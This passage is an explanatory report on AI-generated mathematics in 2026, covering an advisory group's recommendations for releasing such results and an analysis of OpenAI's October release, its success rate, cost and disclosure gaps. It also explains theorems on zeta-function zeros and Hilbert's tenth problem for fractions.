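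- François Charles, of the École normale supérieure in Paris
- Camillo De Lellis and Edward Witten, of the Institute for Advanced Study
- Timothy Gowers, of the Collège de France and Cambridge
- Martin Hairer, of EPFL in Lausanne and Imperial College London
- Nikhil Srivastava, of Berkeley
- Ulrike Tillmann, of Oxford
- Ravi Vakil, of Stanford
- Melanie Matchett Wood, of Harvard

The members receive no payment and offer advice to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics. Hairer writes that the institute provides technical and legal support, and that the members have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public, apart from the usual confidentiality requirements. He published these details a day after the announcement because, in his view, "a torrent of misinformation" had drowned them out. Some news reports presented the group as OpenAI's creation, including the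 Ukrainian article *OpenAI створює консультативну групу з математики* ("OpenAI creates an advisory group on mathematics") by Сизов (2026).

AGMAI cannot make decisions for AI companies, and they can ignore its advice. Сизов quotes OpenAI's post as ruling out advice on how fast the company should proceed with its own work in mathematics. OpenAI planned for the group to help assess the importance of new results and coordinate their publication, although members remained free to offer unsolicited advice.

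Some mathematicians doubted that this was worth the effort. In a comment on Hairer's post, Jerome Buzzi pointed out that AI companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians if they had wanted to meet academic standards. He thought the profession should instead organize itself and work out how to use the new tools. Hairer had already argued in the post that the companies were publishing important results with poor scholarship, and that mathematicians who refused to explain how to do better could hardly complain when nothing improved. He added that refusing would let OpenAI portray them as out-of-touch luddites. He did not claim that the companies would listen, and he expected them to use whatever the group said for publicity.

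### What AGMAI recommended

AGMAI published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on 29 September, eight days after the group introduced itself. It had asked mathematicians what a company should do when it has announced many results without details, as OpenAI had, and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI says "a clear plurality" of respondents supported its recommendations, though a plurality need not be a majority.

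The recommendations depend on whether any person understands the proof. If a mathematician fully understands it and takes responsibility for it, the usual practice applies, which is to post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it. AGMAI wrote most of its recommendations for proofs that nobody yet understands, not even the people who prompted the model.

For each of these, AGMAI wants the company to publish the name of the model, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time it took and the estimated cost of the computation. These details affect what a result shows about a model's ability. A prompt can contain a helpful idea, as when OpenAI gave its agents the Euler solution for the Navier–Stokes effort. The Navier–Stokes proof also cost hundreds of times as much as a typical August result. Without such details, a list of solved problems could give the same weight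 to results that took very different amounts of help and computation.

AGMAI also asks companies to formalize proofs as far as possible. Each formal proof should come with a "challenge file" for a program called Comparator. The file contains the statement of the theorem without its proof, and Comparator checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. A reader then only has to compare a short statement with the original problem, instead of searching thousands of lines of code for a definition that changes the statement's meaning. If formalizing a result would delay its release too long, the company should publish it anyway and state clearly how much it has formalized, since a proof might, for example, assume some accepted theorems from the literature.

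To address unreported failures, AGMAI proposes a separate document for any large release. The document should list all the results, explain how the company chose its problems, and give the number of problems of comparable difficulty that the models tried and failed to solve. Without the restriction to comparable difficulty, a company could raise its apparent success rate by adding easy problems, or make its failures look unimportant by pointing out that they included the Riemann hypothesis. The method of selection also affects the success rate. Problems that researchers pick because they look suitable for a model will give a higher rate than a random sample from a published list.

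AGMAI also wants to know how AI came to be used on each solved problem. OpenAI's choice of problem was part of the argument over credit in the dispute with Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge.

AGMAI also recommends that companies search the literature for related ideas before publishing and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the ideas independently. Companies should have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper with a readable introduction. AGMAI accepts that current models may not match the standards of a good human author, but says companies should still try. The papers should go in scholarly repositories that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of later changes.

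The group also wants companies to help pay for understanding the proofs, with more money for more important or complex results. Existing nonprofit institutions, rather than the companies or AGMAI, would decide who receives the money, so that a company could not direct mathematicians' attention to the results it most wanted to promote.

AGMAI begins with its most far-reaching request, which is that companies stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that the wider scientific community cannot use. The request concerns OpenAI's own research, which the company had said was outside the group's role. In the rest of the document, AGMAI assumes that companies will continue this testing. OpenAI did continue, publishing the October release a week later and three further discoveries on 26 October.

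### The case for releasing results quickly

OpenAI gave two main reasons for making its progress public. On 8 September it wrote that the world should know how fast AI was advancing and what to expect from future models. On 21 September it added that the model's progress had surprised its own mathematicians, and that it had been discussing how to inform the field so that mathematicians could prepare and adapt. It also expected new mathematics to have a wide range of applications.

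These are good reasons to announce a powerful model, but they don't explain why OpenAI should announce solved problems before it could name them. A graduate student choosing a thesis topic on 22 September knew that the model had solved more than 100 problems but couldn't find out whether the chosen one was among them. A list of titles would have removed most of that uncertainty, even without proofs. The drawback is that other researchers can infer from a title that a solution is within reach, as OpenAI had from the rumour about Buckmaster and Alpöge.

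Publishing the proofs lets other mathematicians check and build on them, as some quickly did with the August results. Early publication also protects people who are close to solving a problem themselves, because they can stop or change direction before spending another year on it.

AGMAI agrees that speed matters. Its first guiding principle is that companies should release significant results responsibly and "as soon as possible". Meeting its requirements for citations and readable papers takes time, but the group expects companies to do much of that work with language models, which should shorten the delay. The delay after publication, while people work to understand the proofs, is harder to shorten. OpenAI described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" in its 26 October announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. By then it had asked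 outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organize groups of mathematicians and scientists to study each new result.

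## The 372 published results: fields, sources, age and success rate

The October release consists of 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI sorted into 372 numbered groups, one for each result. News reports gave slightly different totals. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reported more than 350 findings. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reported nearly 400 results and 719 manuscripts. The manuscript count matches the original 722 minus three papers that OpenAI had withdrawn by 8 October.

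Some of the 372 results depend on others. The proof for Hilbert's tenth problem relies on two other results in the release, and according to Leech and colleagues, four other manuscripts cite the one on the zeros of the zeta function. A strong theorem can therefore add several results to the count, and a serious mistake in its proof could remove several of them.

### Fields and dates

The release includes results in number theory and algebraic geometry (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), as well as topology and mathematical physics (Signal Desk). Theoretical computer science is also well represented. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, picked out thirteen manuscripts on computing and quantum physics and called most of them "a small sampling" of what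 he planned to read. If each belongs to a different result, they make up 3.5% of the release, but the field's share is probably a good deal larger because most of his list is only a sample.

Any count by field depends on how one classifies the results. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions belongs to number theory because it concerns equations, and to logic because it asks what an algorithm can decide. A proof may also use methods from outside the problem's field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reported finding his favourite technique, and two papers based on it, in the solutions to problems 207 and 335, which he considered as far apart as two problems could be. The technique comes from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods.

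This range supports OpenAI's September claim about "most areas of mathematics", but it does not show how evenly the results are spread.

The dates on Aaronson's thirteen manuscripts are also relevant to the September count. Ten are dated 23 to 25 September and three are dated 2 to 5 October, all after the announcement of 21 September. Ten manuscripts in three days, on subjects from graph algorithms to quantum matter, suggest that OpenAI prepared them as a batch. It may have had the proofs by 21 September and written them up afterwards. It could also have run the model on many problems at the same time that week, since a few hours for each would then have been enough.

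### Full solutions, special cases and counterexamples

OpenAI classes 63% of the results (about 234) as full solutions. According to Leech and colleagues, another 27% (about 100) solve special cases. Just under 40 results fall in neither category. These could include better bounds, such as a faster algorithm where nobody knows the fastest possible one.

Whether a result counts as a full or partial solution depends on how one states the problem. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes Scientific American on a solution to the four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture. This is a full solution if dimension four is treated as its own problem, but a partial one if the problem is the general Kakeya conjecture, which covers every dimension. OpenAI could move its 63% considerably in either direction by choosing broader or narrower problem statements,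 even with the same theorems.

A partial result can also matter more than a full one. TechSpot reported advances related to three of the five Millennium Prize Problems then still open, though The Straits Times pointed out that none was a full solution. One of these advances, the theorem on the zeros of the zeta function, drew more attention than almost any full solution in the release.

Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples, or 21% of the 372 results. If all 78 count as full solutions, they make up a third of the full solutions, and the model solved the other 156 or so in some other way. Timothy Gowers has pointed out that a machine might find a counterexample by trial and error, but this cannot explain most of the October release. Trial and error may still explain more than the 78, because a faster algorithm, like a counterexample, is a single object that shows what is possible.

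### The success rate

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results are a success rate of about 9.3%. If the exact number of problems was between 3,800 and 4,200, the rate was between 8.9% and 9.8%. The rate for full solutions alone is about 5.9%.

Both calculations assume that each result answers one of the 4,000 problems, which may not be true. For example, the theorem on elliptic curves that supports the proof for Hilbert's tenth problem might have been one of those problems or a step that OpenAI decided to publish separately. OpenAI may also have held back some solutions because nobody had finished checking them or because they seemed too minor, in which case the model solved more problems than the rate indicates.

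The greatest uncertainty is about the problems, because OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it had chosen them or where they came from. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) calls them "research problems", while Leech and colleagues call them "major open problems". These descriptions could refer to very different sets, since every field has a few open questions that all its specialists know and many more that appear only at the end of a single paper.

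The set of 4,000 problems is so large that OpenAI must have used several sources or one very large collection. Even all 645 Erdős problems that were still open in October would make up only 16% of it. The solved problems have varied origins. Hilbert's tenth problem comes from the famous list that David Hilbert presented in 1900. Others are named conjectures with a large literature, and at least one is an open question that two researchers posed in a paper. The unsolved problems could have a different mix of origins, since the model may have solved a high share of the problems from one source and almost none from another.

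The 9.3% success rate is not directly comparable with earlier rates. The 45 to 48% from September came from a set of problems that OpenAI had selected, and the 2% for the August results is based on a rumour. GPT-6 Astra's 3% on hard Erdős problems came from a test that gave no credit for special cases, which make up more than a quarter of the October results. The difference between 9.3% and 3% therefore doesn't show that the internal model was three times as good as Astra.

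The difficulty of the problems matters more than any of these differences. In August the blogger Persiflage wrote that a model could surely generate a huge number of results good enough for a reasonable journal, though not necessarily for a good or great one. If so, a company could reach almost any success rate by choosing problems of the right difficulty. Readers can interpret the 9.3% success rate only if they know which problems the model solved and, ideally, which it did not.

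The total still shows that the model usually failed. About 3,600 of its 4,000 attempts led to no published result, or nearly ten for every success. A list of the problems it failed on would help mathematicians almost as much as the solutions, because it would show where the model's methods stop working.

### How old the problems were

The table below lists fifteen of the problems in order of age. Aaronson and Leech et al. describe most of them. The last column compares each result with the original question, so its labels may differ from OpenAI's.

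| Problem | Who posed it | Year | Best earlier result | October result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, on the zeros of the zeta function | Bernhard Riemann | 1859 | No zeros in narrowing slivers at the edges of the region in question | Partial: no zeros with real part above 7/8 |
| Can an algorithm decide whether any given equation has a solution in fractions? | David Hilbert, for whole numbers | 1900 | No algorithm exists for whole numbers (1970) | Full: no algorithm exists for fractions |
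| Kakeya conjecture, on the size of sets that contain a unit segment in every direction | Grew out of a question by Sōichi Kakeya | 1917 | Proof in three dimensions (2025) | Full for four dimensions only |
| How fast can one multiply two n-by-n matrices? | Volker Strassen | 1969 | About n^2.37 steps | Partial: n^2.25 steps |
| Is n log n the fastest possible time for multiplying n-digit numbers? | Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen | 1971 | An algorithm that takes n log n steps (2019) | Full: a slightly faster algorithm exists |
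| How large a determinant does it take to express the permanent? | Leslie Valiant | 1979 | Quadratic lower bound (2004) | Partial: cubic lower bound |
| L = BPL: do random choices help a program with very little memory? | No single author | 1980s | One can remove the randomness at the cost of some extra memory (1995) | Full: they do not help |
| Fast approximate counting of perfect matchings in any network | No single author | 1980s | A method for networks with two sides (2001) | Full: a method for all networks |
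| Largest gap between two measures of a function's sensitivity | Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy | 1992 | At least a square (1995), at most a fourth power (2019) | Partial: more than a square |
| Fontaine–Mazur conjecture, on the origin of certain Galois representations | Jean-Marc Fontaine and Barry Mazur | 1995 | Most two-dimensional cases at odd primes | Partial: cases at the prime 2 |
| Largest advantage of quantum over randomized algorithms in reading a function's input | Robert Beals and colleagues | 1998 | An exponent between 3 and 4 | Full: an exponent of almost 4 |
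| Can shallow quantum circuits of a certain type compute parity? | Cristopher Moore | 1999 | Not with two layers, or with few extra qubits | Full: they cannot |
| Unique Games Conjecture, on the difficulty of approximate solutions | Subhash Khot | 2002 | Proof of a weaker version (2018) | Full: proof |
| Can a quantum computer carry out any operation with the help of a suitable classical oracle? | Scott Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg | 2007 | One question to the oracle is not enough (2023) | Full: it can |
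| Area law, on entanglement in quantum matter | Arose from a theorem by Matthew Hastings | 2007 | Proof in one dimension (2007) | Full for two dimensions only |

Every problem in the table is at least nineteen years old, and the median age is about forty. But these are among the best-known problems in the release, and obscure ones may be much younger.

The date given for a problem can be that of an earlier, related question. In 1900 Hilbert asked only about solutions in whole numbers, and the version for fractions came later. In 1917 Kakeya asked about the area in which one can turn a needle around, and other mathematicians later developed his question into a conjecture about dimension. Problems of the same age may also have received very different amounts of attention. Matrix multiplication has been an active subject since 1969, with many small improvements to the record, while other questions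 stay untouched for decades.

Around half the problems in the table would fail a strict version of OpenAI's August rule, which required a decade without progress. Researchers had made major advances since 2016 on several of them, including Kakeya's conjecture, integer multiplication and the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson writes that many of his colleagues had been closing in on the parity problem. If OpenAI applied the August rule to the September count, the count may exclude some of the most famous problems in the release.

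Recent progress can make an old problem much easier, which affects how one should judge a solution. Specialists who are close to an answer might have found it themselves within a few years, however old the question was. Recent progress can also give a model the tools it needs. For example, the proof of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture in 2025 gave anyone working on dimension four new methods to try.

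Sometimes a problem stays open because people are trying to prove the wrong answer. This happened with the unit-distance conjecture, and probably with the oracle problem in the table. Aaronson, who posed the oracle problem with Kuperberg, writes that most specialists expected the opposite of the model's positive answer. Hardly anyone doubted that L = BPL was true, and many researchers had spent decades trying to prove it, so the time it stayed open is better evidence of difficulty.

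### The Proof Atlas ranking

As another measure of importance, Leech and colleagues report that the release includes 90 of the top 500 open problems on Proof Atlas, a website that ranks open problems from all of mathematics and uses AI models to decide which belong at the top. These 90 account for 24% of the 372 results.

The model seems to have done better on the top 500 problems than on the rest. Even if it tried all 500, it produced results for at least 18% of them. The other 282 results came from at least 3,500 problems, a rate of at most 8.1%. If each result matches one problem, the model's success rate was at least twice as high on the top 500 as elsewhere.

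This is surprising if one expects the most important problems to be the hardest. One explanation is that OpenAI was more willing to publish partial results on famous problems. A theorem that excludes some possible zeros of the zeta function is a major advance, while a similar step on an obscure question might not be worth a manuscript. OpenAI may also have used more computing power on famous problems or tried them more often. Famous problems also have large literatures, with many partial results and methods that a model can combine.

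A model's ranking of importance depends largely on what people have written, so it probably favours problems with a name, a long history and many citations. It may undervalue a question that only a few specialists know but that blocks progress in their field. The 90 also include partial results, since the Riemann hypothesis would appear near the top of almost any such list. If OpenAI's overall share of full solutions, 63%, applied to the 90, about 57 would be full solutions. The real number could easily be lower, because a partial result is most likely to merit publication when the problem is famous.

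### One agent, one prompt and three hours

OpenAI produced almost all of the results with a single AI agent and a single prompt, according to a Scientific American report quoted by Slashdot. That setup is much closer to what an individual researcher could do with a commercial model than the Navier–Stokes effort was.

According to OpenAI's announcement, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the version of ChatGPT that uses the most computation per question. The actual time may have been longer or shorter. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this much computation corresponds to between 1 and 20 million tokens and costs $100 to $1,000.

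At the upper end of that range, all 372 results together would have taken 7.4 billion tokens. The Navier–Stokes proof alone took 130 billion, more than seventeen times as many. On the lower reading of OpenAI's figure, the August results cost about $200 each, within the range of $100 to $1,000.

OpenAI's average covers only the successful attempts, and the model made almost eleven attempts for each published result. If failed attempts used as much computing power as successful ones, each result required about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro. On Leech and colleagues' estimate, this would cost between about $1,100 and $11,000 per result, or $400,000 to $4 million for all 4,000 problems. Failed attempts may have used more computing power than successful ones, because the model can stop early if it finds a proof but may otherwise continue until it reaches a limit.

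OpenAI noted in the repository that the theorem on the zeros of the zeta function did not come from the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that it required far more than three hours of computing. If OpenAI included it in the average, a typical result may have taken less than three hours, since a few proofs that take very long to compute can raise an average considerably.

"A single prompt" could also describe different amounts of help. The prompt might contain only the problem statement, or it might also suggest a method and list relevant papers. OpenAI could have given the model the same prompt several times and kept the best answer. The phrase also may not include the work done after a proof. In August, people used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then wrote the Lean versions as a separate step.

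### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI followed AGMAI's recommendations only in part.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | "An internal frontier model", without a name |
| Prompts | For ten results |
| Summaries of the model's reasoning | For ten results |
| Time and computing cost | Estimates in terms of ChatGPT Pro use |
| Method of choosing problems | No explanation in the announcement |
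| Number of comparable problems that the model failed to solve | A total of about 4,000 attempts |
| Scholarly repository outside the control of AI companies | GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft |
| An end to testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Continued testing |

The ten summaries cover less than 3% of the results. For the other 362, readers cannot tell how much help the prompt contained or whether the model adapted an argument from a particular paper. The summaries could also give a false impression of how the model normally works if OpenAI picked results with unusually clear reasoning.

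Leech and colleagues object that OpenAI calls these compressed summaries "reasoning traces". A full trace would include failed approaches, changes of plan and the sources the model consulted, all of which a summary may leave out. These details could help a mathematician understand why a strange construction works, or help settle a dispute over credit. OpenAI has a commercial reason to withhold full traces, because competitors could train their own models on them, but it could still have published more prompts and summaries.

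OpenAI also did not give a failure rate for each difficulty level, which would have been much more useful than the overall rate of 90.7%.

OpenAI introduced rules for revising and citing the papers on GitHub, and said it was still looking into repositories run by the mathematical community. It also promised to improve citations and explanations in future releases. It said it would fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on major AI results, but did not say whether independent institutions would choose the recipients, as AGMAI wanted.

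OpenAI openly rejected the request to stop testing. It argued that testing its internal models on mathematics and other sciences helps it build tools for those fields faster. It also said it was working to release the model responsibly. After a release, outside researchers could give the model the same problems, including those it had failed to solve, and measure its success rate themselves.

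## Results in number theory: zeros of the zeta function and equations in fractions

Two of the best-known results in the October release are in number theory. One is a theorem on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. It is a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved in full about six weeks after the release. The other is a proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary equation has a solution in fractions.

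### The zeta function and its zeros

For a number s greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Leonhard Euler showed that the zeta function is also a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p^(−s)), for each prime p. Multiplying out the product gives every term 1/n^s exactly once, because every whole number factors into primes in exactly one way. The function can therefore provide information about primes, even though its definition doesn't involve them.

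In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to all complex numbers s except 1 and asked where it equals zero. It has "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. All the others lie in the critical strip, the part of the complex plane where the real part of s is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero in the strip has real part 1/2. The two zeros in the strip closest to the real axis are at about 1/2 + 14.13i and 1/2 − 14.13i.

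The zeros determine how far the number of primes differs from its estimated value. Near a large number t, about one number in log t is prime, so a good estimate for the number of primes up to x is Li(x), the integral of 1/log t from 2 to x. Each zero adds a wave to the difference between the actual count and this estimate. For a zero β + iγ, the height of the wave grows roughly like x^β, and γ determines how often it rises and falls. A single zero with a large real part could therefore cause large errors, no matter how many other zeros have real part 1/2.

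A Dirichlet L-function is a variant of the zeta sum in which the weight of each term 1/n^s depends on the remainder when n is divided by a fixed number q, the modulus. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) gives the example of q = 4, where remainder 1 has weight +1, remainder 3 has weight −1 and even numbers have weight 0. The sum is 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …. Its zeros determine how evenly the odd primes split between those with remainder 1, such as 5 and 13, and those with remainder 3, such as 3 and 7. The generalized Riemann hypothesis extends Riemann's claim to the zeros of all these functions.

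### What the quasi-Riemann theorem excludes

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that, for some number θ below 1, no zero has a real part above θ. The internal model proved this with θ = 7/8 for the zeta function and for every Dirichlet L-function, regardless of modulus.

The theorem also excludes zeros from a band on the left side of the strip. Riemann found an equation that relates ζ(s) to ζ(1 − s), so if ρ is a zero in the strip, then 1 − ρ is one too. A zero at 0.1 − 20i, for example, would require another at 0.9 + 20i, which the theorem rules out. So no zero has a real part between 0 and 1/8 or between 7/8 and 1, and together these two bands make up a quarter of the strip. The zeros of Dirichlet L-functions have a similar symmetry.

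Until then, nobody had excluded zeros from a band of any fixed width. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved in 1896 that no zero has real part exactly 1. Later mathematicians pushed the boundary slightly into the strip, but by less and less as the imaginary part t grows. According to *Zero-free regions for the Riemann zeta function* (2019), for large t there are no zeros with real part above

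1 − 1/(49.13 (log t)^(2/3) (log log t)^(1/3)).

When t is 10 to the power of one million, this excludes less than a millionth of the strip's width on each side.

By 2020 other mathematicians had proved that more than five-twelfths of the zeros lie exactly on the line with real part 1/2. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had improved this bound, as an unintended byproduct of a request to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Results of this kind don't exclude zeros from any band, because even if 99.9% of the zeros were on the line, one of the others could be as close to the edge as the earlier theorems allow.

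### Siegel zeros

For Dirichlet L-functions, there was a gap even in the narrow region near the edge. Lu, Zaman and Zhao (2026), in *Numerical computations concerning Landau–Siegel zeros*, give the standard theorem. For each modulus q, the L-functions together have at most one zero σ + it in the region

σ ≥ 1 − c/log max(q, q|t|, 10),

where c is a fixed positive number. The possible exception is a Siegel zero. It would be a real number β very close to 1, and it would belong to an L-function whose weights are all 1, −1 or 0.

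A Siegel zero β would make the primes very uneven across the remainders on division by q. Normally, each of the φ(q) remainders that can contain infinitely many primes would have about Li(x)/φ(q) primes up to x. With a Siegel zero, half of them would have about (Li(x) − Li(x^β))/φ(q), and the other half about (Li(x) + Li(x^β))/φ(q). Because β is so close to 1, x^β would be almost equal to x until x became extremely large. Up to that point, half the remainders would have hardly any primes and the other half would have about twice their usual share.

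Lu and colleagues checked by computer that there is no such zero at or above 1 − 1/(5 log q) for any modulus q up to 10^10. For q near 10^10, the check covers only numbers above about 0.991. The quasi-Riemann theorem rules out all zeros above 7/8, including any that close to 1, for infinitely many moduli, which no computation could check.

The theorem also replaces a 1935 result of Carl Ludwig Siegel with an explicit bound of 7/8 for every modulus. Siegel limited how close to 1 such a zero could be, but his proof gave no way to calculate the constant in the limit. Many later theorems that used his result had the same defect.

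### Counting primes up to 10²⁴

In *Consequences of progress toward the Riemann Hypothesis*, Cook (2026) explains what the theorem means for counting primes. If no zero has a real part above θ, the error in Li(x), an estimate of the number of primes up to x, is at most a constant times x^θ log x. For x = 10^24, ignoring the constant and the logarithm, θ = 7/8 gives an error of order 10^21, while the full Riemann hypothesis, with θ = 1/2, gives 10^12.

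There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes up to 10^24. An error of 10^21 would be around 5% of them, and an error of 10^12 would be less than one part in ten billion. The actual error is about 1.7 × 10^10.

The logarithm matters at this size, however. The natural logarithm of 10^24 is about 55, and 55 × 10^21 is more than the number of primes being counted. If the constant is close to 1, the 7/8 bound is therefore useless at 10^24, but at 10^100 it limits the error to less than one part in ten million. The best earlier bound was

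x exp(−c (log x)^(3/5)/(log log x)^(1/5)),

which eventually becomes larger than x^θ for any θ below 1.

Many applications need only an error smaller than x by a fixed power of x, and the exact power matters less. This is why Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University could say in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the quasi-Riemann theorem.

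The exact power still matters for Gary Miller's 1976 test, which tries one base after another to show that a number n is composite. Under the generalized Riemann hypothesis, the test only needs to try bases up to 2(log n)², or about a million for a 300-digit number. With 7/8 in place of the hypothesis's 1/2, the limit becomes roughly (log n)^8, or about 5 × 10^22. The theorem makes no difference to everyday computing, though, because, as Leech and colleagues point out, tests that choose their bases at random are already fast.

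### The 199-page proof

According to Leech and colleagues, the paper proves a new sieve, and its stated main contribution is making two existing comparison methods compatible. The oldest sieve, named after Eratosthenes, finds primes by crossing out the multiples of 2, 3, 5 and so on. Modern sieves usually give inequalities instead of lists. A "large sieve", for example, limits how many sums in a family can be large at once. Such a limit can help exclude zeros, because a zero of an L-function near the edge of the strip produces unusually large sums over primes.

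A comparison argument generally estimates the same quantity in two ways. If a zero in a certain place would make the estimates contradict each other, there can't be a zero there. Two such arguments can be difficult to combine, even if experts understand each one well, because they may apply to different sums or different families of L-functions. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine that the proof is a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts.

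The proof relies partly on techniques that Dunn and Radziwiłł pioneered. In 2021 they studied cubic Gauss sums, which combine the weights of certain L-functions with points on a circle. Ernst Kummer had noticed in 1846 that these sums seemed to point in some directions more often than others. Dunn and Radziwiłł confirmed a later prediction about this bias, assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis. They also showed, under the same assumption, that a large sieve for cubic weights could not be improved as many specialists had hoped, and they found a correction term that made a stronger estimate possible.

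OpenAI published a Lean proof of the quasi-Riemann theorem, and Leech and colleagues link to an independent replication. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library of mathematics, so OpenAI had little opportunity to change the meaning of the problem by accident.

### Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions

In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that there is no such procedure, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. Together they showed how to turn any computer program into an equation that has a whole-number solution exactly when the program eventually stops. Hilbert's procedure could therefore be used to tell whether any given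 program stops, which Alan Turing had proved impossible in 1936.

This proof does not carry over to fractions, because an equation such as 2x = 1 can have a solution in fractions without having any in whole numbers. Leech and colleagues give the example of y² = x³ − 2, which has only two solutions in whole numbers, x = 3 with y = 5 or −5, but infinitely many in fractions, including x = 129/100 and y = 383/1000. The equation for a program that never stops might still have a solution in fractions.

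One way around this would be to add a condition that forces the unknowns to be whole numbers. Suppose q(t, y₁, …, yₙ) = 0 has a solution in fractions y₁, …, yₙ exactly when t is a whole number. To find out whether p(x₁, x₂) = 0 has a solution in whole numbers, one could then ask whether

p(x₁, x₂)² + q(x₁, y₁, …, yₙ)² + q(x₂, z₁, …, zₙ)² = 0

has a solution in fractions. A sum of squares is zero only if every square is zero, so x₁ and x₂ would have to be whole numbers that solve the original equation. An algorithm for fractions would then also work for whole numbers, which contradicts the 1970 theorem.

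Nobody has found a suitable q. Logicians call such a q an existential definition of the integers in the rational numbers, because it requires only that certain fractions exist. Robinson defined the integers in the rational numbers in 1949, but her formula also contains conditions that must hold for all fractions, and a single equation can't express those. An existential definition may not exist, and a conjecture that Barry Mazur published in 1992 implies that it doesn't.

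The internal model's 62-page proof avoids defining the integers within the fractions. It doesn't need to define them, because translating an unsolvable problem into equations over the fractions is enough to show that no algorithm works for every equation. An algorithm could still exist for a narrower class, such as all equations in two unknowns.

### The elliptic-curve and modularity theorems

The proof depends on two other theorems from the October release. One of them concerns elliptic curves, which are equations like y² = x³ − 2. A line through two fractional solutions usually meets the curve at a third, and the tangent at one solution usually meets it at another. The tangent at (3, 5), for instance, meets the curve again at (129/100, 383/1000). The rank of the curve is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others in this way, apart from a finite number.

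No known algorithm is guaranteed to find the rank of every elliptic curve. Mathematicians can calculate an upper bound on the rank from a Selmer group, usually most easily from the one associated with the prime 2. A "converse" theorem uses information about the Selmer group to draw conclusions about the curve's L-function. When the Selmer group indicates a rank of 0 or 1, earlier theorems by Benedict Gross, Don Zagier and Victor Kolyvagin can then confirm that rank. The model proved a converse theorem at the prime 2 for curves with a fractional solution where y = 0.

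Mathematicians had already used control over ranks to extend the 1970 theorem. In 2024 and 2025, Peter Koymans and Carlo Pagano, and separately Levent Alpöge, Manjul Bhargava, Wei Ho and Ari Shnidman, settled Hilbert's tenth problem for the integers of every number field. Koymans and Pagano constructed elliptic curves whose rank is positive and stays the same over a larger number field. The other team proved that some abelian varieties, which generalize elliptic curves to higher dimensions, have the same property. The problem remained open for the rational numbers.

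The other theorem proves cases of the Fontaine–Mazur conjecture at the prime 2. A Galois representation describes symmetries of algebraic numbers using matrices. The conjecture predicts which of these representations come from geometry, and in the two-dimensional case it links them to modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem by establishing such a link for a large class of elliptic curves. Earlier work on the conjecture mostly dealt with odd primes, because several standard methods fail at 2.

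If either theorem were wrong, Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions would be open again until somebody repaired the proof. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues described both as unconfirmed, so the formal evidence is weaker than for the quasi-Riemann theorem. A Lean version of the 62-page argument that assumed both theorems would show only that the answer follows from them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

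### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, of Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. It covers Dirichlet L-functions as well as the zeta function, so it implies the quasi-Riemann theorem in full. He published it only as Lean code. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), the code has 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. A prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it.

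The proof is based on a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for equations modulo a prime. The method limits the number N of solutions by constructing a polynomial that vanishes to order M at each one. N × M cannot exceed the polynomial's degree, so a larger M gives a better limit on N. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this order of vanishing. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating the order of vanishing with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain has about √X steps.

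*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three parts:

1. The theta lifts and other tools from number theory give an upper bound for certain sums over primes, after one subtracts their expected size. For any small ε, there are arbitrarily large numbers Y such that the combined sum is at most x^(1/2 + 9ε) for every x between Y and Y^(3/2).
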